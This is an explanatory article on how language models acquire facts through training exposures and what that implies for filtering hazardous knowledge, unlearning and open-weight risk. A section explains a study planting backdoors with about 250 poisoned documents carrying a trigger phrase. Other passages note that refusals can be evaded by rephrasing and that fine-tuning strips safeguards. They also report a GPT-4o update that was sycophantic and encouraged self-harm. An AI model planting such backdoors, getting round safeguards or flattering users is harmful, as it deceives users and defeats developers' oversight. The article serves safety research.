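# How language models learn facts, and what that means for controlling what they know

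## What does it mean for a model to know a fact, and where can developers intervene?

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT build their answers by repeating that computation one fragment at a time. Almost everything a model can state about the world comes from the documents its developers trained it on, and some of those documents contain hazardous information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

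One remedy is to build a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge but keeps the rest. The target domain is the subject a developer wants the model not to know. The retained domain is everything the model should still know, especially neighbouring subjects such as ordinary virology, which imprecise removal damages most. Whether this remedy can work depends on how models learn facts and on what counts as knowing one.

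### From a document to an answer

Suppose one web page contains this invented fact: "The lighthouse at Skerrow is the work of the engineer Edith Vann." Software first splits the page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The model that processes them is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. These set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the next. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which were trained to study the removal of hazardous text, had 6.9 billion parameters each.

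At each position on the page, the network assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "the engineer" it has no reason to favour "Edith", so say it gives that token a probability of 0.001. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that really comes next, here −ln(0.001), or about 6.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be about 0.7, so lower is better. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which states for each parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. A gradient update moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

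θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After the update, "Edith" is a little more likely in that context. Learning the fact is just a repetition of such updates. Training on the page slightly changes a great many parameters, and the model uses those same parameters for everything else it does.

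The passage about the lighthouse also shares its update with other passages, because developers average the loss over a batch and make one update for the whole batch. In the fine-tuning runs of O'Brien and colleagues, a batch held 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens at most, and pretraining batches are usually far larger. Later batches on other subjects can push the same parameters back. A single exposure, meaning one time the model is trained on a text that states the fact, may therefore have little lasting effect.

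Most exposures happen in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a broad range of text. For the 6.9-billion-parameter models, it covered 500 billion tokens of web data. A shorter stage of 50 billion tokens followed, called annealing or midtraining, in which developers reset the learning rate and raise the share of high-quality and specialist text. A page on lighthouse engineering that was one among hundreds of millions in pretraining could appear several times in this stage, with little training left afterwards in which the model might forget it. Fine-tuning comes last and trains the model on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make it an assistant that follows instructions. It updates the model in the same way as the earlier stages, so it can also add facts.

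When somebody asks who designed the lighthouse, the model has no access to the page. It uses its fixed parameters to compute a probability for each possible next token, given the question, and the system picks "Edith" or another token. If the model has a search tool, or the user has pasted the page into the prompt, it can instead take the name from the retrieved or pasted text.

### Testing for the fact

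The most direct test is to read off the probability of the right answer. Answers usually span several tokens, so Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If the model gives "Edith" a probability of 0.2 and then "Vann" 0.9, the full name scores 0.18. That score means little alone, partly because longer answers multiply more probabilities and so score lower. *Inside-Out* therefore compares correct answers with plausible wrong ones, and defines knowledge of a fact as the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If "Edith Vann" scores higher than three of four other engineers' names, the model knows the fact to degree 0.75. It knows the fact perfectly only if this fraction is 1 for every phrasing of the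 question.

The result depends on where the scores come from. Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores from a small classifier trained on its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. Across three open models of seven to nine billion parameters, the internal scores captured 40% more knowledge on average, in relative terms. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So if a developer asked about Skerrow 1,000 times and never saw Vann's name, that would still be weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

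Free recall, in which the model must produce the answer unaided, is closer to ordinary use. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) measured it on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply the missing name when given the source passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it without the passage, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed ("Which lighthouse did Edith Vann design?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when answering directly. When the models could reason first, they failed to recall 11–12%.

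The gap between encoding and recall was widest for rare facts. For the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts but directly recalled only 63.3% of those it had encoded. Developers tend to favour Wikipedia in training data, so these percentages may not carry over to specialist papers. But developers of filtered models worry about obscure technical details, and a model's failure to answer questions about such details is the weakest evidence that it doesn't know them.

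Multiple choice only requires the model to recognise the answer, so it is more sensitive to weak traces of a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions, which depressed free recall in nearly every model, were no harder than direct ones when the answer options were shown. The result also depends on the scoring method. Evaluators can take the option letter with the highest probability, compare the probabilities of the answer texts, or let the model write freely. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared scoring methods on a model that had undergone unlearning, using an adversarial prompt meant to bring the knowledge back. On the same dataset, the model scored 53.9% by option letter and 26.3% by free-form answer. A low score is also ambiguous. In an example from *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the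 Microscope* (2025), the multiple-choice result looks normal enough but the free-form responses are malformed, which points to damage to the model's ability to write as much as to a missing fact.

The tester can also give the model a small amount of further training and ask again. If training on unrelated text brings back the Skerrow answer, the most likely explanation is that the information was still in the weights. If the new text is about Skerrow, the model may have learned the fact from that text, so the tester needs a comparison with a model that never encountered the fact. The faster the suspect model improves relative to that control, the stronger the evidence that it retained some of the information.

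These tests can give different results for the same model and all be valid. For a product that answers questions, free recall matters most. A claim that a model doesn't know a fact holds up only if the model also fails the recognition and recovery tests, which are the easiest to pass.

### WMDP-Bio and the longest answer

Much of the evidence on hazardous knowledge comes from a single multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, which is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It is a public set of about 1,200 four-option questions written by subject experts. The questions are deliberately harmless, but they cover background that a person working toward a weapon would also need, so a score can stand in for knowledge that nobody wants to publish. One is about which animal researchers used in a study of chronic renal insufficiency, with pigs, goats, rats and mice as the options.

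O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) similarly reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of questions, and that options like "All of the above" are usually correct when they appear. The same paper examined 172 questions that Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered correctly whatever the order of the options. When the researchers deleted the question, the model still chose correctly in every order for 39 of them.

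O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. After 550 billion tokens of training, it scored only about four points higher than a person would by always choosing the longest answer. A filtered model that scores 45% might know a fair amount of biology, or it might have learned to favor long answers.

To fix this, they built two cleaner versions. For the first, they discarded every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the list of options. Instead, the researchers compute a length-corrected probability for each answer separately and mark the question correct if the true answer has the highest one. They had to drop questions with options such as "All of the above", which make no sense without the other options. Where the two versions disagree, the second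 is probably the better guide to stored facts, since it gives the model less chance to rely on test-taking habits. Neither measures whether a model could help someone carry out a plan, which may also require skill with images and tools.

### Four points of intervention

Developers can first intervene before training, by filtering target-domain text out of the pretraining data, either as whole documents or as single tokens. The parameters then receive no updates from the removed text, and if the Skerrow sentence appeared nowhere else, the weights hold no trace of it to recover. But filters miss documents, and each missed document exposes the model to target-domain text. A model might also piece a removed fact together from harmless text that the filter correctly kept. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers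 may discover bad curation only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again to fix it.

During training, developers can include the target-domain text and try to control how it changes the weights. In knowledge localization, they direct the updates so that knowledge of a chosen domain is stored in parameters they can later remove. Until then, the model keeps all of that knowledge, which is useful if trusted users need a version that has it. After the removal, how much remains depends on how much was also stored in the other parameters. A cruder method is to mix false statements about the domain into the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried this during annealing and found no compelling gain over filtering alone.

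In unlearning, the developer updates a finished model so that it no longer shows knowledge of the target domain, often while also training on retained-domain text to limit damage to other knowledge. One such method, circuit breaking, changes the internal activations that target-domain text produces so that they no longer resemble the original ones. Unlearning takes much less compute than a new pretraining run, and developers can use it when they discover a hazard late. However, the later updates may only mask the effects of the original exposures, leaving them in the weights. *Position* (2026), a critique of how freely researchers use the term "machine unlearning", points out that a model's failure to emit an answer does not show that the knowledge is gone, and cites cases in which a little extra fine-tuning exposed it.

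The last measures apply at the point of use. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate classifiers that screen prompts and outputs. Refusal training changes the weights, but it mainly affects what the model does with a fact it still holds, and an external classifier leaves the weights unchanged. Either measure would leave the model's knowledge of Edith Vann intact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the filtering study by EleutherAI, one of the groups behind it, argues for acting earlier because a model that never learned the dangerous material is unlikely to be much help even to a user who gets past every refusal.

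### Why open weights change the problem

How useful each of these measures is depends on who holds the parameters. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's servers, and people use it through a website or a programming interface, so the developer can screen traffic, close accounts and replace the model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found that an update was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it but would have no control over copies already on other people's machines.

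Anyone who has the model file can run it without the developer's classifiers, which are separate programs, and can make gradient updates as the developer did. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and even fine-tuning for innocent purposes can undo them by accident. Enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard, so Casper and colleagues conclude that practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently difficult. This is why there is interest in filtering and in tamper resistance, the amount of further training needed to restore or install the unwanted knowledge. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering held out more than ten times as long as the unlearning methods they compared it with.

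Open release is not necessarily a mistake, since it lets outsiders do safety research on models near the frontier and spreads control of the technology more widely. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are only six to twelve months behind closed ones, so a capability that worries the developer of a closed model today may soon appear in an open model, which nobody can withdraw once it is released.

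Someone who downloads a model can remove a filter or a refusal, but has to supply any knowledge the model lacks. How much protection this gives depends on three questions. The first is how little text it takes to teach a fact, since no filter on training data catches everything. The second is why removing knowledge after training so often fails to last. The third is whether a model can report the gaps in its own knowledge, since nobody can test it on every fact in a domain.

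## How many times must a model read a fact to learn it?

In controlled experiments with closely spaced exposures, language models learn most invented facts within a few hundred exposures and gain little after about a thousand. In an ordinary training run, however, billions of tokens can pass between two pages that state the same obscure fact, and the model loses part of what it gained from the first page before it reaches the second. A developer whose filter misses some hazardous text therefore has to consider how far apart the exposures are as well as how many there are.

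### What one exposure does

Much of the current understanding comes from *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024). The experiment used OLMo, an open model whose developers published snapshots of the weights from many points in training, along with the exact order of the training data. Chang and colleagues could therefore restart the run after about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens and continue it almost exactly as before, but with some new passages added to the batches.

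GPT-4 wrote 120 of these passages, each an encyclopedia-style description of something that does not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model read 40 of them ten times in identical wording, another 40 in ten different wordings, and the last 40 only once. Repeats came 100 updates apart. Ordinary training then continued for another 1,500 updates so the researchers could track how the model forgot the facts.

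To test what the model had learned, the researchers wrote fifteen unfinished sentences for each passage. Five copied the passage word for word, five reworded it, and five could be completed only by combining statements from different parts of it. After every update, they recorded the log-probability the model assigned to the missing ending.

Plotted over time, the log-probability of the fact looks like the edge of a saw. It jumps after each exposure and peaks a few updates later, because the training software blends each gradient with the ones before it, so a single batch keeps moving the weights for a while. It then falls as the model trains on other text, and the next exposure raises it again from a slightly higher level. A model learns a fact by accumulating these small gains faster than it loses them.

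This also explains how a fact can build up for a long time without showing in the model's answers. A gain of about 0.7 in log probability doubles the probability. If "Edith" starts with a probability of 0.001 after "the engineer", that probability has to double nine times to reach about one half, and after five doublings it is still only about 3%. Chang and colleagues suggest that a fact appears in a model's output once its accumulated probability exceeds that of rival answers, but they measured only probabilities, not what the model would write.

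The jumps were largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that required combining statements. A seven-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than a one-billion-parameter model, but the snapshot taken after 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one taken after 170 billion. If that holds generally, a model trained for longer knows more because it has seen more facts often enough to learn them, not because it learns facts more quickly.

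### How quickly the gain fades

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting by the share of the gain that remains, R(t), where t is the number of updates since the peak that followed the last exposure. R is 1 at that peak. It is 0 when the log-probability has fallen back to its level before the first exposure. Between two times t₁ and t₂, the share changes by

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The base of the logarithm is 10, judging by the figures in the paper. The decay constant *a* ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 for the larger model. At a value of 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the gain between the 10th and the 100th update, and another quarter between the 100th and the 1,000th. Forgetting is quick at first and then very slow. (The paper calls this a power law, but the formula is logarithmic.)

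If the line continues downward, it eventually reaches zero. When a fact recurs at longer intervals than that, the model loses everything it gained from one reading before the next, so the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call this limit the learnability threshold. For the larger model, they estimate it at about 70 billion to just over a trillion tokens, depending on the snapshot, the type of test sentence and whether the wording varied.

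By one of the lower estimates, the gain from reading a page lasts 87 billion tokens. If 30 pages about the Skerrow lighthouse are spread evenly through a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens, the model reads one every 50 billion tokens, so the gains can accumulate. With ten pages, the interval is 150 billion tokens, and the model loses the gain from each page before it reads the next.

That would make filtering much easier, but the threshold is the least well-supported number in the paper. The researchers tracked the facts for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure, and even their shortest estimate is more than ten times that length. They caution that the real threshold probably differs between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. Real pages also don't arrive at even intervals. Several may appear close together by chance, and the model has little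 time to forget those that appear in the late annealing stage.

Batch size also changes the result. OLMo's normal batch has 2,048 sequences, or about 4 million tokens. When Chang and colleagues cut it to 128 sequences, each exposure produced a larger gain that faded sooner, and the estimated threshold fell from 87 billion tokens to about 2.5 billion. Most of that 35-fold drop occurs because the smaller batches give sixteen times as many updates for the same amount of text. Counted in updates, the threshold fell from roughly 21,000 to 9,400. They tried only these two batch sizes. If the trend continues upward, the very large batches of frontier training would give a rare fact even longer to recur, so forgetting would be less reliable at removing facts that a filter missed.

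### Repeating a page or rewording it

In the OLMo experiment, copies of the same page gave larger jumps than different pages on the same subject, even on the reworded test sentences. But the gains from copies tended to fade faster, and after 2,000 updates the two groups had reached about the same level.

Chang and colleagues see the slower fading as one reason that removing duplicate pages from a corpus produces better models, but the support for this is patchy. At the middle snapshot, varied wording lowered the decay constant from 0.25 to 0.21 on copied sentences, but only to 0.23 on reworded ones. At the last snapshot, varied wording made no difference on reworded sentences, and on sentences that required combining statements, the gain from identical copies faded more slowly than the gain from varied wording. With small batches, varied wording gave no consistent advantage.

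There is better evidence that varied wording makes a fact usable. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people. They cite their earlier finding that a model can recite a biography it has only seen in one wording but can answer almost no questions about it, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people.

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, reproduced a similar effect in four-layer models. The models were trained on 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens, which stood in for facts, and ten artificial templates stood in for written contexts. Each pair appeared in one to nine of the templates during training. Pairs that appeared in more templates took longer to learn. But in some set-ups, a model that had seen each pair in very few templates never learned to recall it in a new one, however long it trained. When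 training was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best. These models are far too small to supply numbers for real ones, but the results show how variety can slow learning at first and still be necessary in the end.

Ten missed copies of one page are therefore more likely to leave a developer's model able to continue the text from its opening words, while ten missed pages by different writers are more likely to leave it with knowledge it can use to answer a question.

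### Counts from controlled experiments

Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies give the clearest counts, because the researchers controlled the program that generated every sentence in the corpus. Each invented person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The program chose among 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the order of the sentences. The researchers trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million people. The models stored about 1 bit of knowledge per parameter after 100 exposures to each fact, and about 2 bits after 1,000.

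In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) mixed 2,048 invented facts into ordinary web text, a less strange corpus than one made only of biographies. This was groundwork for a study of how facts transfer between languages. A language model turned each fact, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", into 200 to 300 short texts that resembled blog posts, advertisements or forum replies. The researchers trained models of 360 million parameters with different numbers of exposures, then asked them five multiple-choice questions about each fact, each with four options.

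Accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to a maximum of 96%, climbing fast up to about 300 exposures and levelling off near 1,000. This agrees well with the results from the biographies, although the text here was much more natural. A second set of facts, about people with common names, started at 60% with no exposures, presumably because many of the right answers were easy to guess. Without a measurement at zero exposures, this 60% would have looked like learning.

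The figure of 300 is not a reliable guide to how many exposures a large commercial model needs. The test was multiple choice, not free recall, and, more importantly, the exposures were close together. Gaber and colleagues trained their small models on about 7 billion tokens, so 300 exposures meant one about every 24 million tokens, which left little time for forgetting. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly over that run, 300 exposures would be 50 billion tokens apart, not far below the shortest estimates of the learnability threshold. However, a larger model gains more from each exposure. Nobody has published a controlled exposure curve at that scale, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

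### Why natural text seems to need more

Counts from real corpora are usually higher. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tested them on facts such as which company makes the Boeing 747. To estimate how often a model had read a fact, they counted the sentences that named both the subject and the answer. The models were right 26–33% of the time on facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences, and 79–89% of the time on facts with more.

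Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the chance of a right answer after *x* sentences:

P(correct) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

The exponent α measures how efficiently a model learns, and it was 0.120 for the best of the eight models. With that value, the formula predicts 34% accuracy after ten sentences, 49% after 100 and 62% after 1,000. It underestimates accuracy on very common facts, on which the same model scored 85%. Even so, learning looks much slower here than in the experiment with invented facts, where models were close to their ceiling at 1,000.

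The two tests had different questions and different numbers of options, which may explain some of this. But a lot of it probably comes from what the researchers counted. The sentence "Edith Vann is buried within sight of the lighthouse at Skerrow" would add one to the count because it names both the engineer and the lighthouse, though it doesn't say that she designed it. If one in ten sentences naming both states the fact, 3,000 of them contain 300 exposures. Other studies count even more loosely, by how often the subject appears. Gaber and colleagues suggest that this overcounting is one reason learning from natural text has appeared so slow.

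Mentions are hard to count. "Buffalo" can be a city or an American football team, and a page about the team may just call it "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labels Wikipedia so that every mention of a person, place or thing, including pronouns and nicknames, points to the right entry in a database. More than 97% of the passages found through these labels were about the right entity, compared with 27% for the loosest kind of text search. The number of passages that mention the subject and the answer together predicted a model's accuracy better than mentions of the subject alone or visits to the subject's Wikipedia page.

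Gottesman and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the labelled text and tested it every 20,000 updates. As expected, it generally recalled frequent facts better. But it also learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer had appeared together only one to ten times, and it forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared together more than 1,000 times. Some of this forgetting is unsurprising, because the model learns more of the frequent facts and so has more of them to forget. Some of the rare facts it got right may be good guesses, as when a surname suggests a person's country, but it would be unwise to assume that all of them are.

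Wording may account for some of the rest. Among the most frequent facts, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that spelled out both names. That is only a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues call for experiments that replace "he" or "the team" with the full name to see whether recall improves.

Two studies seem to disagree about which facts larger models learn better. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models did better on frequent facts but hardly better on rare ones, while Christoph and colleagues found nearly the reverse. This may be because the first group asked models to produce the answer, while the second asked them to rank a list of options. A larger model might learn a rare fact just well enough to recognise the answer but not to produce it. Neither group tested this explanation.

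Counts of how often a fact appears in natural text are therefore a poor guide to how many hazardous pages a filter can safely miss. Even if those counts suggest that a model needs about a thousand mentions to learn a fact, a few hundred missed pages could be enough if they are technical articles that state the fact outright. Each such article is a full exposure, so the steep part of the curve from controlled experiments applies.

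### How much can a model hold?

Another hope is that the model will run out of room. Its parameters are finite, and better-known facts might displace an obscure one. Judging this requires measuring knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and ten bits settle a choice among 1,024. If each of 1,024 engineers was equally likely to have designed the Skerrow lighthouse, learning that Edith Vann designed it takes ten bits.

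Allen-Zhu and Li could count bits because they knew how many possibilities their generator had chosen from. With all the dates, cities, universities and so on, there were S₀ possible sets of attributes for each person, and log₂ S₀ is about 47.6. For N people and a model with P parameters, the attributes contribute

bits per parameter = N × (log₂ S₀ − p / ln 2) / P

where *p* is the model's average loss on one person's full set of attributes. If the model always predicts them correctly, *p* is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. If it can only guess at random, the bracket comes to zero. A second term covers the names. One million perfectly learned people come to about 55 million bits in all, and a model of roughly 30 million parameters can hold them.

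Capacity after 1,000 exposures was about 2 bits per parameter for deep and shallow models and for several architectures, and no model in the main experiments got above 2.3. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, but its capacity was lower by a factor of just 1.3. Compressing the trained weights to eight bits each made no real difference, but compressing them to four bits cut capacity by more than half.

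Morris and colleagues arrived at a higher number by removing meaning from the problem altogether. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Such a sequence contains exactly 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and there is no grammar or pattern that could help a model predict it. The researchers then worked out how many bits it would take to write down the whole dataset with the trained model's predictions as an aid. The saving is what the model has memorised:

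memorised bits = bits in the dataset − bits still needed with the model's help

As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient updates may not find the most compact way to store the data.

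The estimates of 2 and 3.6 differ because the experiments measure different things. A model trained on biographies has to extract facts from many different sentences and needs some parameters for the sentences themselves, whereas a model trained on random sequences only has to memorise them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same general approach to random labels and small models and got only about 0.8, so there is evidently no universal constant. For the question of hazardous facts, though, even a fivefold difference does not matter.

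A model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits of knowledge at 2 bits per parameter. A hazardous text of 5,000 words would hold 50,000 bits at ten bits per word, which is a generous allowance. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together run to about 20 billion words but hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than one bit per word. Even at ten bits per word, the text would take up one part in 280,000 of the model's capacity, or about one part in 110,000 if the model held only 0.8 bits per parameter. A thousand such texts would take up less than 1% of the capacity at either rate.

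Capacity limits how much of its training corpus a model can memorise. At 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model has room for only about 0.002 bits per token of a 15-trillion-token corpus, so it can't retain most of the particulars. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised less about individual passages once they were full, and began to learn patterns that many passages share. But capacity limits only the total, not which particulars the model keeps. A hazardous fact takes up only a few bits, and the model will still learn it if it recurs often enough. Limited capacity therefore can't be relied on to keep a small body of hazardous knowledge out of a model.

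### What low-value text does to rare facts

Low-value text limits how well models learn rare facts far more than lack of space does. Allen-Zhu and Li made one-eighth of the training tokens biographies that they wanted the model to learn. The rest was junk, describing people from a pool of 100 million, so large that most of them never appeared. The junk stood in for the serial numbers and other one-off details that fill much of the web. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 300 exposures, it stored a third as much as a model with 100 exposures and no junk, and even 1,000 exposures did not quite close the gap.

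The most likely reason the junk did this is that its new and unpredictable details kept producing large gradient updates, which disturbed whatever the model had just learned. Repetitive text produces only small updates once the model can predict it. In another run, the researchers drew the junk from only 1,000 people, whose details kept recurring, and the model learned the useful passages as well as if there had been no junk. Those passages were just as far apart as before, so the longer wait between them can't be the whole explanation. The junk also didn't fill the model up, since the model learned almost nothing from it.

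The noise of the web is doubtful protection against a model learning from the occasional hazardous page. The artificial junk was about as disruptive as text can be, while a lot of real low-value text, such as menus and advertising copy, is closer to the harmless repetitive kind. Noise would also hold back rare facts that the developer wants the model to learn, including those in the retained domain.

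Most importantly, the model can learn which text is useful. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, junk text reduced how much the model learned from 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. With 300 exposures, the model learned as much as it did from 100 without junk. They compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. Much of the text that worries developers of filtered models is scientific, and scientific papers have many similar signals in their layout and citations. Developers also routinely remove low-quality pages from their corpora to make their models more knowledgeable. If the biography results hold for these corpora, this cleaning also makes the model learn more from each hazardous page that the filter misses.

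## How many missed documents can a filter afford?

A developer can estimate how many times a model will read a fact that the filter was meant to remove:

exposures = documents stating the fact × miss rate × passes over the data

A filter's miss rate is the share of targeted documents that it fails to remove. Suppose 400 pages state that Edith Vann designed the Skerrow lighthouse. A filter with a 5% miss rate leaves 20 of them, so one pass, or complete run through the corpus, gives the model 20 exposures. If the pass covers 10 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million, the model is updated 2.5 million times, and the fact appears about once every 125,000 updates, or every 500 billion tokens. That interval falls within the range of estimates for the learnability threshold, which run from about 70 billion to just over a trillion tokens, so the 20 pages might teach the model the fact or might have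 no lasting effect.

The same calculation for other invented cases, with one pass over 10 trillion tokens, gives these results:

| Pages stating the fact | 1% miss rate | 5% miss rate | 15% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 exposures | 2 exposures, 5 trillion tokens apart | 6 exposures, 1.7 trillion apart |
| 400 | 4 exposures, 2.5 trillion apart | 20 exposures, 500 billion apart | 60 exposures, 170 billion apart |
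| 4,000 | 40 exposures, 250 billion apart | 200 exposures, 50 billion apart | 600 exposures, 17 billion apart |

A very good filter can leave more exposures to a common fact than a poor filter leaves to an obscure one. A miss rate is therefore of little use to a developer who doesn't know how many pages state the fact.

### Filling in the numbers

That number varies widely. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the training corpus of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appeared very often, while the vast majority appeared far less. Specific statements can also be counted if the corpus is searchable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) searched the OLMo-2 corpus for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each problem in a public mathematics test. About half of the 346 stretches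 turned up, with a median of three occurrences. Only 8% appeared in the general web text, so most of the exposure came from collections of mathematical material. Hazardous technical statements may likewise cluster in specialist collections, which developers tend to favour in the annealing stage. An exact search misses reworded statements, so the true count is probably higher.

A medical classifier gives some idea of what miss rate is achievable. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report an F1 score of 0.94 for their document classifier on web pages. F1 combines precision, the share of removed documents that were medical, with recall, the share of medical documents that the classifier caught. If the two were equal, both would be 0.94, and the miss rate would be about 6%.

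The same average miss rate can leave very different numbers of pages for different facts. If misses fall at random, a filter with a 5% miss rate will usually let through between 11 and 29 of the 400 pages that state a fact. But suppose the filter fails to recognise one kind of document, such as old engineering reports with unusual vocabulary. It might then pass all 400 pages for one fact in twenty and none for the other nineteen, with the same overall miss rate of 5%.

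Developers may not notice such a blind spot if they test the filter with its own labels. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) acknowledges this risk in its own experiments on removing medical knowledge, where the classifier that chose the training data also chose some of the test documents.

The last factor is the number of passes over the data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh data, although the benefit shrinks after many passes. They measured overall loss, not memory for particular facts, but their result supports counting a page read twice as roughly two exposures. Other steps in data preparation can also add exposures. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, some filters that select high-quality text increased the proportion of leaked test questions in the training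 mix. Such filters might also increase the proportion of technical pages that a hazard filter had missed.

### Why 250 documents can plant a backdoor

The best-known count of harmful training documents, 250, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on corpora that contained planted documents. Each planted document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

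The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of planted documents also determined whether a trigger could switch the model's output from English to German.

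A model may need fewer or more than 250 pages to learn a fact. A gibberish trigger is much easier to learn than a fact. The trigger phrase is rare, so little of the clean text is likely to undo what the model learns about it. Any random tokens will do as the response, so the model only has to learn that every token becomes about equally likely after the trigger. Each planted document reinforces this at hundreds of positions, whereas a page about the lighthouse reinforces "Edith Vann" at only two or three. To answer a question, the model must also rank that name above the names of other engineers, even if the question is worded nothing like the page.

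Clean text can even help a model learn a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to create a backdoor, but mixing the same examples with clean ones created it reliably. The clean examples had the same task and format, which made it clear that the trigger distinguished the poisoned ones. It is hard to see how unrelated web pages could similarly help a model learn the name of a lighthouse engineer.

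The planted documents were also close together, with one about every billion tokens in the largest runs. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, and Souly and colleagues didn't test any spacing close to that. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, so a model can forget backdoors too.

### A larger corpus dilutes facts

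Experiments with invented biographies suggest that whether a model learns a fact depends on more than the number of exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-million-parameter model on educational web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up a quarter of the mix or less, the model recalled almost none of their details. Above about 30%, recall rose steadily.

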